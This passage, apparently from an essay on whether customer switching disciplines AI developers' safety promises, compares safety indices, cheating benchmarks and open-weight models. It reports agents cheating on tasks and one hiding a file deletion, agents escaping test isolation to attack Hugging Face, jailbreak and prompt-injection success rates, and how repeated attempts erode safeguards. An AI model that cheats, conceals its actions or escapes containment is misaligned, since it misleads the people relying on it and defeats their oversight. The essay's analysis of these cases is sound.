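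A more convincing case comes from credit ratings. In July 2011, S&P found inconsistencies in how it rated one type of bond backed by commercial mortgages, and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a nearly finished deal, which then collapsed. Issuers and investors were unhappy about this, and S&P got no work on that type of bond for more than a year (Baghai and Becker, 2016, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*).

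Agencies often rate the same bond, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's grades with those from Moody's and Fitch. After the shutout, S&P's grades were on average 0.1 to 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher. The difference was larger for big deals and for issuers that brought a lot of business, and other types of commercial mortgage bond showed no such change. The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), found that S&P won back part of its lost work as it eased its standards.

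Customers punished S&P about as hard as customers can, and it responded by giving more generous ratings to those who paid it. This counts against the view that the threat of losing customers is enough to discipline a company. A company that has just lost its customers also has less reputation to protect, so it may take more risks to win them back, roughly as we would expect under the third view.

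*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) describes a 2007 memorandum in which Raymond McDaniel, then head of Moody's, suggested that competition may penalise good ratings. It also quotes the complaint that issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades, which leaves few people asking for accuracy. Competition can help when users want accuracy. Baghai and Becker mention evidence that insurers' ratings, which mainly serve people buying life insurance, improved after a second agency challenged a monopoly.

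### Car owners who wanted to pass

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess pollution. A garage that passes a dirty car breaks the law and harms the public, but it pleases the car's owner.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 of these stations from 2007 to 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage. An extra rival raised a car's chance of passing by roughly 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed. Each further rival added less, and the effect stopped growing at around the sixth.

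Bennett and colleagues checked whether stations in areas with many stations might have learned tricks from their neighbours. They looked at stations that don't compete for customers because they test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by city governments. These stations' pass rates didn't rise when other stations were nearby. The effect of competition was also bigger for cars whose results were easier to fake.

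The state fixes the price of a test at $11 or about $27, depending on the area, so stations can't attract customers with a discount. They make most of their money from repairs, which can bring in more than $2,000 a year from one car. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year. New stations, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

Switching costs made it easier for stations to be honest here, whereas the usual worry is that lock-in lets companies treat customers badly. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to change stations, and competition had little effect on how stations treated them, because these customers would return even if the station was honest.

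AI developers have more ways to compete than these garages, such as cutting prices or improving their models, which should weaken the pressure to be lenient. Most businesses also don't want a dangerous model. But some want fewer refusals, less monitoring and no stored data, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. For such safeguards, a market where customers can switch easily could resemble New York's emissions tests more than Hörner's model, in which customers leave after one bad result.

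### Polluters whose customers were unharmed

Car owners gained from bad tests, but in most pollution cases a company's customers neither gain nor lose very much. A bank whose AI supplier weakens a safeguard against biological weapons is probably closer to those customers than to the car owners.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) asked in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* whether polluters lose business on top of what the law makes them pay. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured how much each company's share price moved over the two days around the first press report. They had records of the fine for 148 of the violations.

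A fall in market value reflects all the losses investors expect from the news, including fines, damages and cleanup costs. Subtracting those three from the fall gives an estimate of the reputational loss. If a company's value fell by $50 million and its legal and cleanup costs came to $48 million, the estimated loss from customers and partners trusting it less would be only $2 million.

Karpoff and colleagues found that after news of an environmental violation, a company's value fell by about as much as its legal penalties, so almost all of the loss came from what the company would have to pay. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and got the same result. They found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either.

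Fraud against investors is very different. In a 2008 study of American companies caught misstating their accounts, Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that the reputational loss was more than seven times all the legal penalties combined. These companies had deceived investors, whose money they would need again. The usual explanation for the difference is that people punish a company when they fear it will harm them next, and a polluting factory's customers have no such fear if the product itself is fine.

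Share prices are limited evidence because they measure investors' guesses over two days. They won't reflect the loss of a large customer a year later unless investors expected it. A breach by an AI developer might also make customers doubt its other promises in a way that a chemical spill does not. Still, two studies covering several decades found no sign that customers, on average, punish companies for harming strangers. For promises about catastrophic risk, this is the most discouraging evidence from these cases.

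### What decided whether customers punished

| Case | Could rivals take the customers? | Did the failure hurt the buyer? | Did buyers want the quality? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChuoAoyama | Mostly | Yes | Yes | About 23% of clients left after the suspension |
| Boeing | Only after years | Yes | Yes | Many airlines stayed and took compensation |
| Rating agencies after 2008 | Partly | Investors, but seldom the issuers who paid | Issuers often didn't | A small loss of share over 16 years |
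| Emissions stations | Yes | No | No | Customers left stations that failed them |
| Polluters | Varied | Usually not | Mostly indifferent | No clear loss beyond legal costs |

Whether buyers want the quality seems to matter most. If they do, spare capacity at rivals strengthens their threat to leave. If they would rather not have it, spare capacity helps them find a more lenient supplier, and adding competitors makes the problem worse. Policies that make it easier to switch AI developers would therefore strengthen some safety promises and could weaken others.

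How hard buyers press a supplier depends on how much it has harmed them. Boeing's customers couldn't easily leave, but they had lost money and flights, so they pressed hard for compensation and got it. Customers with nothing at stake are unlikely to complain for long, even when leaving would be easy.

Rivals' spare capacity mostly affects how quickly customers can switch. Rival auditors could take on more than a hundred Japanese clients within months, but Airbus couldn't have done anything similar for airlines. Frontier AI is probably closer to auditing, except when computing power is scarce. Whether a rival with spare capacity is any safer is a harder question, and after 2008 customers who switched rating agencies would not have found a safer one.

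None of these features explains why ChuoAoyama's clients waited. They had known about the fraud for about two years, other auditors existed, and they had an interest in accounts that investors would believe. They moved when a regulator declared that the whole firm had a problem and forced many of them to look elsewhere. A $1 million fine under California's law would hardly affect an AI developer's finances, but it would be an official finding that the developer had broken its own safety framework, which might lose it more business than the press coverage had. Unlike the Japanese suspension, though, the fine wouldn't force any customers to try a rival.

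## Whether a safer rival exists

Leaving a developer over a broken safety promise achieves little if every other developer is just as careless. The safety difference *v* in the buyer's inequality is then zero, and disappointed customers can move between developers without giving any of them a reason to improve. Frontier AI is arguably already in this position, because the leading developers have all weakened their promises to pause, and models from all of them cheat in tests.

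Whether a safer rival exists depends on what a customer means by "safer". The customer might want a model that follows instructions and doesn't cheat or leak data, a developer that keeps its promises, or to reduce the risk to the world by buying from a company that is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can sell a well-behaved model while quietly dropping a promise about biological weapons, or keep all its promises after making very few.

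### How the developers' grades compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies rather than single models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

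| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

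Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points, roughly the step from a C+ to a B-. Most of it comes from governance, current harms and openness. The two have the same poor grade in existential safety, which covers how well a company is prepared to control future systems at least as capable as people. This domain is the most closely tied to lowering the risk to the world, and it gives customers little reason to prefer any of the three leaders. One reviewer complained of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only slightly on the largest risks.

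The gap between the leaders and xAI, the developer of Grok, is much larger, so an xAI customer that cares about safety has better alternatives. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive about 95% of enterprise API spending, according to Menlo Ventures, so most customers are choosing among three companies with similar grades.

The grades also depend on how much a company discloses. In this edition xAI failed to return the survey for the first time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute can't verify companies' claims, and it can't judge how well they protect their models from theft because they rarely publish the details. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which some customers wouldn't count as safety.

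An older study came closer to measuring whether developers keep their promises. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, covering testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple only four. Two people scored every company separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so a one- or two-point gap among the leaders means very little.

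The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. A zero means only that the scorers found no public evidence, and a company might protect its weights well but sensibly not disclose how.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to the safeguards it had promised. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI set four conditions for doing this:

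1. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out, but the reasoning behind the clause has some merit. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguard prevents less harm than before and still gets in the way of honest users. Problems arise when several developers reason this way.

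Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10. Developers A and B are both at 8, and developer C releases a comparable model at 3. If A and B have clauses like OpenAI's, each could argue for lowering its safeguards to 4, since that is still better than C. If both did, anyone looking for dangerous help would have three weakly protected models to try instead of one, even though A and B may each have judged correctly that its own change would make little difference.

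Customers also have less reason to leave C. Before A and B relaxed, a customer leaving C would have gained five points of protection. Now it would gain only one, which is probably not worth the cost of switching. So a clause tied to rivals' conduct lets the other developers relax and also helps the first offender keep its customers.

The fourth condition does limit the damage, because it stops two developers from excusing each other indefinitely. If C later goes back up to 8, A and B can't both stay at 4 by citing each other, since neither is more protective than the other. At least on paper, they have to restore their safeguards.

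A lot then depends on who applies the conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the people who judge whether a rival's lapse justifies weaker safeguards also have to worry about losing sales to that rival.

OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, but it has been rewriting the framework since the summer. Other developers have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Its reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. They thought that under every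 developer's framework, the developer needn't apply its rules strictly when competitors don't have similar ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

These clauses also make punishment harder because a developer that openly relaxes a safeguard under a clause it published in advance can say it has kept its promise. A customer who objects then has to argue that the promise was bad, which is a much weaker complaint than a broken promise.

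### How differently the models behave

Developers with similar promises can still sell quite different products. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety test results for models from many developers. One of its tests measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

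Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios several times each and measured how often they cheated. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
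| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that developers differ. But cheating can vary as much among one company's models as it does between companies. A business that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash could cut cheating by 54.8 percentage points by switching to Gemini 4 Neon, and by only another 7.2 points by moving on to GPT-6.2 Astra. It can therefore get most of the improvement without leaving Google, so Google doesn't lose a customer over its worst model.

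The exact order of the top models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly up to Gemini 4 Neon's result. A model would score GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% if it cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this could explain a gap as large as 0.8% to 62.8%.

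The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A company whose agents handle email from strangers might reasonably care more about resistance to these attacks than about cheating.

Other tests make the developers look more alike. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks, and 21 of them cheated. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes. But models may still differ in how often they cheat, and Gray Swan's results suggest they do.

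Kouremetis also found that adding a stern warning to the prompt, with a list of forbidden behaviour, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a warning made cheating worse in four models. A customer that can improve its current model's behaviour by adding a paragraph to the prompt has less reason to switch to a rival's.

Newer models from the same developer aren't always better behaved either. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted unrequested attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had turned off the filters that would normally block such activity, so the test measured what the model would try rather than what a customer would see.

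### Why a better-behaved model may not make the world safer

Gray Swan also tests how easily people can trick models into helping with biological weapons. Single attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Astra's rate is less than half of Neon's, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 77% against Astra (1 − 0.971⁵⁰ ≈ 0.77) and about 96% against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth, but repeated attempts clearly reduce Astra's relative advantage.

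An attacker can also choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. If a bank moves its loan summaries from a careless developer to a careful one, the careless developer's model is still available to everyone else. The switch makes the bank's own work safer, but it changes the risk to the world only by moving revenue from one developer to the other. That revenue pays for the next generation of models, so the shift matters if enough customers do the same. But a single bank contributes very little to this effect and bears the whole cost of its own switch.

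### Anthropic's training delay

The best recent evidence that developers treat catastrophic risk differently is a delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

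Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push its models forward to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help improve future ones.

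The delay also goes beyond what the developers had offered in the first half of the year. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support an option to slow down or pause, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out that each had made this depend on other companies stopping at the same time. None had committed to going first, as Anthropic has now done, though only for six weeks.

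Anthropic's slowdown in November is weaker evidence that it keeps its word, because it had dropped its promise to pause in February and no such promise required it to slow down. Customers couldn't have relied on the slowdown in advance, and they can't rely on it happening again. Outsiders also can't check that training would otherwise have started in November. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, a time when looking careful is useful, although investors might equally dislike a delay.

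Customers haven't yet had to decide whether to reward it, since Anthropic's current models are unaffected. They will have to in 2027 if a rival has a better model on sale during the weeks when Anthropic would have released its own. If businesses move to the rival then, other developers will learn that going first means losing customers.

### What a procurement team can see

A procurement team can observe a model's behaviour fairly well. It can try the model on its own work, count the mistakes, and compare its results with independent tests on public trackers. Such tests are still scarce. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on one such tracker, notes that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own evaluations.

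It is harder to see whether a developer keeps its word. A patient buyer can notice a late report or a reworded framework, but not a skipped test. The timing of a test can also matter. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had used a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this.

Buyers can see very little of the risk to the world, because it depends on how well a developer guards its weights, what it does with unreleased models, and how other developers respond. The index's existential safety grades are about the best information a procurement team can get, but the index doesn't replace testing a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in production.

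The rankings differ on which developer is best. OpenAI ranks first for its White House commitments and its low rate of cheating, while Anthropic ranks first in the index. Google ranks below both on all three measures. The rankings are more consistent about the bottom, where xAI has a failing grade and one of the highest rates of cheating.

OpenAI's record shows that a developer can do well on one kind of safety and poorly on another. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Agents in the test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. In December, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating that Gray Swan measured. OpenAI may have worked harder on cheating because of the incident, which is what customers should want. But the December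 figure doesn't show buyers how carefully the company ran its tests in July.

Buyers will probably respond mostly to how a model behaves, because they can see it and it affects them. Competition then rewards developers for selling agents that don't delete other people's files. It does much less to reward them for keeping promises about security or dangerous capabilities, because buyers can seldom tell whether those promises have been kept.

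### When one developer's breach hurts the others

Customers who can't tell careful developers from careless ones may judge them all by the same incidents. Three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The headline on the page was about "AI agents" going rogue again. That could easily lower a reader's opinion of AI agents in general without changing how they rank the companies.

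Economists call this collective reputation, and it weakens the threat of punishment. The competitive developer in the example from the section on dominant developers would save 20 by breaking its safety promise and expects to lose 27 if customers blame it alone, so it keeps the promise. If customers can't tell it apart from two other developers, and the loss falls equally on all three, it expects to lose only 9, so it does better by breaking the promise. The other two lose 18 between them for something they didn't do.

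A developer that spends more on safety pays the whole cost, but its rivals get two-thirds of the resulting improvement in customers' trust.

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Zvika Neeman, Aniko Öry and Jungju Yu, 2019) compares two companies selling under one shared brand with the same companies selling under separate brands. It finds that a shared brand tempts each company to rely on the other's effort, but can also encourage effort. A company with an excellent reputation of its own may stop trying, as in Holmström's argument about monopoly. Under a shared brand, customers can't become as sure of either company, so each is less able to rely on its past reputation. Which effect is stronger depends on what customers believed at the start and how they learn about quality.

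Frontier developers are probably more tempted to rely on others' effort than on their own reputations, because after the incidents of 2026 it is hard to argue that any of them has an excellent one.

Shared reputation also gives careful developers a reason either to press the others to improve or to set themselves apart. One way to do this is to form an industry association for safety, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments found that the forum's six members scored 74% on average, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes technical reports that may help its members comply. But its members are also some of the largest AI companies and might have scored just as well without it.

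### What a visible gap is worth

The counterargument is that ratings can make the differences visible, so that a safer developer can win business from a careless one. To illustrate what Gray Swan's figures might be worth to a buyer, suppose a company runs its agents on Gemini 4 Neon and spends $200, an invented figure, to fix the problem each time an agent cheats. Moving to GPT-6.2 Astra would prevent 7.2 cases of cheating per 100 tasks, saving an average of $14.40 per task.

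In the customer-service example from the first section, leaving cost $0.8 million a year. At $14.40 per task, the company would have to run about 56,000 tasks a year to recover that cost, which isn't many for a large business. The true number is probably much higher, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent has a chance to cheat. If only one in ten everyday tasks offers that chance, the company would need to run about 560,000 tasks a year.

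So a gap in behaviour can matter enough to make a heavy user switch developers, and it could easily decide which developer gets a new project, since there is no old system to rebuild. This weakens the claim that leaving is pointless, but the gap may not last. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so a single update can remove most of a developer's disadvantage. A company planning three years ahead would be unwise to rebuild its software over a difference that might disappear within months.

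Customers who respond to this kind of gap also reward only good behaviour in the product. They can reward a developer for keeping its promises about catastrophic risks only if someone independent inspects the company and reports the findings. In July the Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

That began to change in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently, but each within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential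 information and ask for delays.

METR now works inside both companies that most business customers are choosing between. If the two give it similar access, it could eventually tell customers which one keeps its promises better, and a bad report on one developer would hurt that developer more than its rival.

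## Open-weight models as an alternative

A business that trusts none of the leading developers can stop renting their closed models, which run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and switch to an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own computers, or pay a hosting company to run it. This option gives buyers a credible threat to leave over price. The threat is much weaker when a developer breaks a safety promise, because the open model often has fewer protections than the closed model it would replace.

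### How good the open models are

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model scored 55 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and cost half as much per token. Willison pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had scored so well against the leaders before.

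Western buyers can also choose Large 4, from the French company Mistral, or Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compared these models on a public coding test, DeepSWE, and on private tests built from work in its own businesses, which it kept out of Ergo's training data. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's coding tasks | Amazon's very long tasks |
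|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |

Kimi and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5 on the public test, but Opus led Ergo by 20 points on Amazon's coding tasks and by 40 points on the very long tasks. Public scores may therefore make open models look like closer substitutes than they are. Amazon wanted Ergo to look good, so it probably hasn't exaggerated these gaps.

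Ergo is much cheaper, though, at an average of $1.41 per task on Amazon's coding test. That is about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5 (roughly $14), according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Choosing Ergo saves about $12.70 per task but adds about 20 failures per 100 tasks, so it saves money overall only if each failure costs the company less than about $64. An hour of an engineer's time on a failed task probably costs more than that. On easier work, where both models succeed, Ergo saves the company money.

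Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, estimated in September that open models reach a given level of ability about four months after closed ones. A business that doesn't need the newest abilities can wait that long.

### How much business has moved

Open models do a lot of companies' AI work for very little money. They handled 19% of US companies' tokens in September, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. The figures come from 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news report on Menlo Ventures' latest survey. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, which accounts for the low share of spending:

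(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

Other counts are higher. The software company Databricks runs a gateway that gives its customers access to many models. Open models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake (2026), *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). These figures come from an index that draws on more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise* (2026)). But the comparison includes only models that Databricks hosts itself, so the 30.9% is too high if its customers mostly reach closed models through outside providers. At Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, open models accounted for 56% of gateway tokens in August and 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*).

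Ramp's late-summer figure of 6.4% is the share of AI-buying businesses that paid a routing platform, or 3.6% of all businesses in the sample. These platforms also sell access to closed models, so Ramp thinks the true share for open models is lower. However, the figure doesn't count companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every available measure of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

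### Whether the threat has lowered prices

In its June update, Ramp saw none of the broad price cuts it would expect if the big American developers were losing much business. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced a series of price cuts, but Ramp didn't think adoption of open models was driving them. In November, Kharazian expected SpaceXAI, a closed rival, to put more pressure on prices.

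Low adoption of open models is weak evidence that they put no pressure on developers, because the threat of switching can work even if few customers switch. If a developer cuts its prices in time, its customers stay and open models' share hardly changes. Developers had some warning, since platforms serving cheap open models were among the fastest-growing vendors in Ramp's data in the spring. Open models probably contributed to the lower prices, but nobody has measured how much.

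### What the safety evaluations found

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. These results, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, are more than a year old, and the US commerce secretary used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

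A later evaluation was kinder to the open model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, the centre downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models as the public gets them, with their filters switched on:

- **Hijacking:** None of 31 publicly known attacks took over an agent built on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.
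- **Hacking:** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws.
- **Biology:** It answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models.

So developers of open models can make them considerably safer if they try. But CAISI treats its misuse results as a minimum estimate of the risk, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards even if the model resists jailbreaks well.

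British and American evaluators jointly tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, in July and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer filters, so these numbers measure hacking skill and don't show whose safeguards are better.

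Moonshot seems to have taken the problem seriously when it built the next version. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The cuts therefore made the model somewhat worse at hacking, but it is still far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

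### Who bears the risk

Most of the businesses that might switch care little about weaker safeguards against misuse, because the harm would fall mostly on strangers. They have more reason to care about hijacking, because an attacker who takes over a company's agent can steal that company's data.

A business that runs a model on its own servers also has no outside provider watching for abuse. Many of the companies that objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention would count that as an advantage, and so would a criminal. (If the business pays a hosting company to run the model, the host could still monitor requests.)

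No one can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. If the developer of a closed model finds that it helps with something dangerous, the developer can add a filter for every customer or withdraw the model. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi, but it can't take back the old one. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that defenders have only a short time before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

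Nobody can recall an open-weight model from a buyer, and its behaviour stays the same until the buyer updates it. The buyer's prompts and tests therefore keep working, and the developer can't quietly weaken the model. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) adds that companies get more assurance that nobody will use their data to train a competing product.

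The buyer can also add its own safeguards, for example by filtering the model's inputs and outputs or by training it further. Further training is harder than adding filters, which is fairly easy. Few people who build AI software do any further training, and 91% of those who do rely on outside partners, according to 观察者网. Most buyers would probably use the model more or less as its developer released it.

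### Why a broken promise is harder to punish

Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for a closed model. Running an open model would cost $0.4 million a year. Switching would add $0.5 million a year for three years, and weaker results and extra staff would add another $0.6 million a year. The total is $1.5 million a year, so the company would save money by switching unless the developer cut its price to about that level. The company can threaten to leave when it negotiates, and the developer has good reason to believe the threat.

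Now suppose the developer has cut its price to $1.5 million and then drops a misuse safeguard that the company values at $0.2 million a year. The open model doesn't have that safeguard either, so leaving wouldn't get it back. The safety difference *v* in the buyer's inequality is zero, or negative if the open model lacks other protections that the closed one still has, so the company stays. If the safeguard had cost the developer $0.1 million a year to run for this customer, dropping it also offset part of the price cut.

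Open-weight models can help hold closed developers to promises about privacy and stability. If a developer starts keeping data it had promised to delete, a buyer can solve the problem completely by running an open-weight model on its own servers. The same is true if the developer changes or retires a model it had promised to keep available.

Open-weight models could also push closed developers to loosen other restrictions. A customer annoyed by refusals or monitoring can point to a cheaper open-weight model with less of both. There is little direct evidence of this so far. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the competing offer that got attention came from OpenAI, another closed developer.

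Clauses like OpenAI's, which tie a developer's safeguards to its rivals', make the problem worse. An open-weight model with strong hacking skills could trigger such a clause. In the earlier example, developers A and B had to restore their safeguards once C improved its own. If C's model is open-weight, the unprotected version stays in circulation, and A and B could keep citing it until newer models make it irrelevant.

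Lower prices can also weaken a developer's incentive to keep its promises by leaving it less future profit to lose. In the earlier example, the dominant developer whose customers could leave risked losing 72 to save 20. If competition from open models cut its yearly profit from 40 to 10, it would risk only 18 to save the same 20, so it would do better by breaking the promise.

### The case for openness

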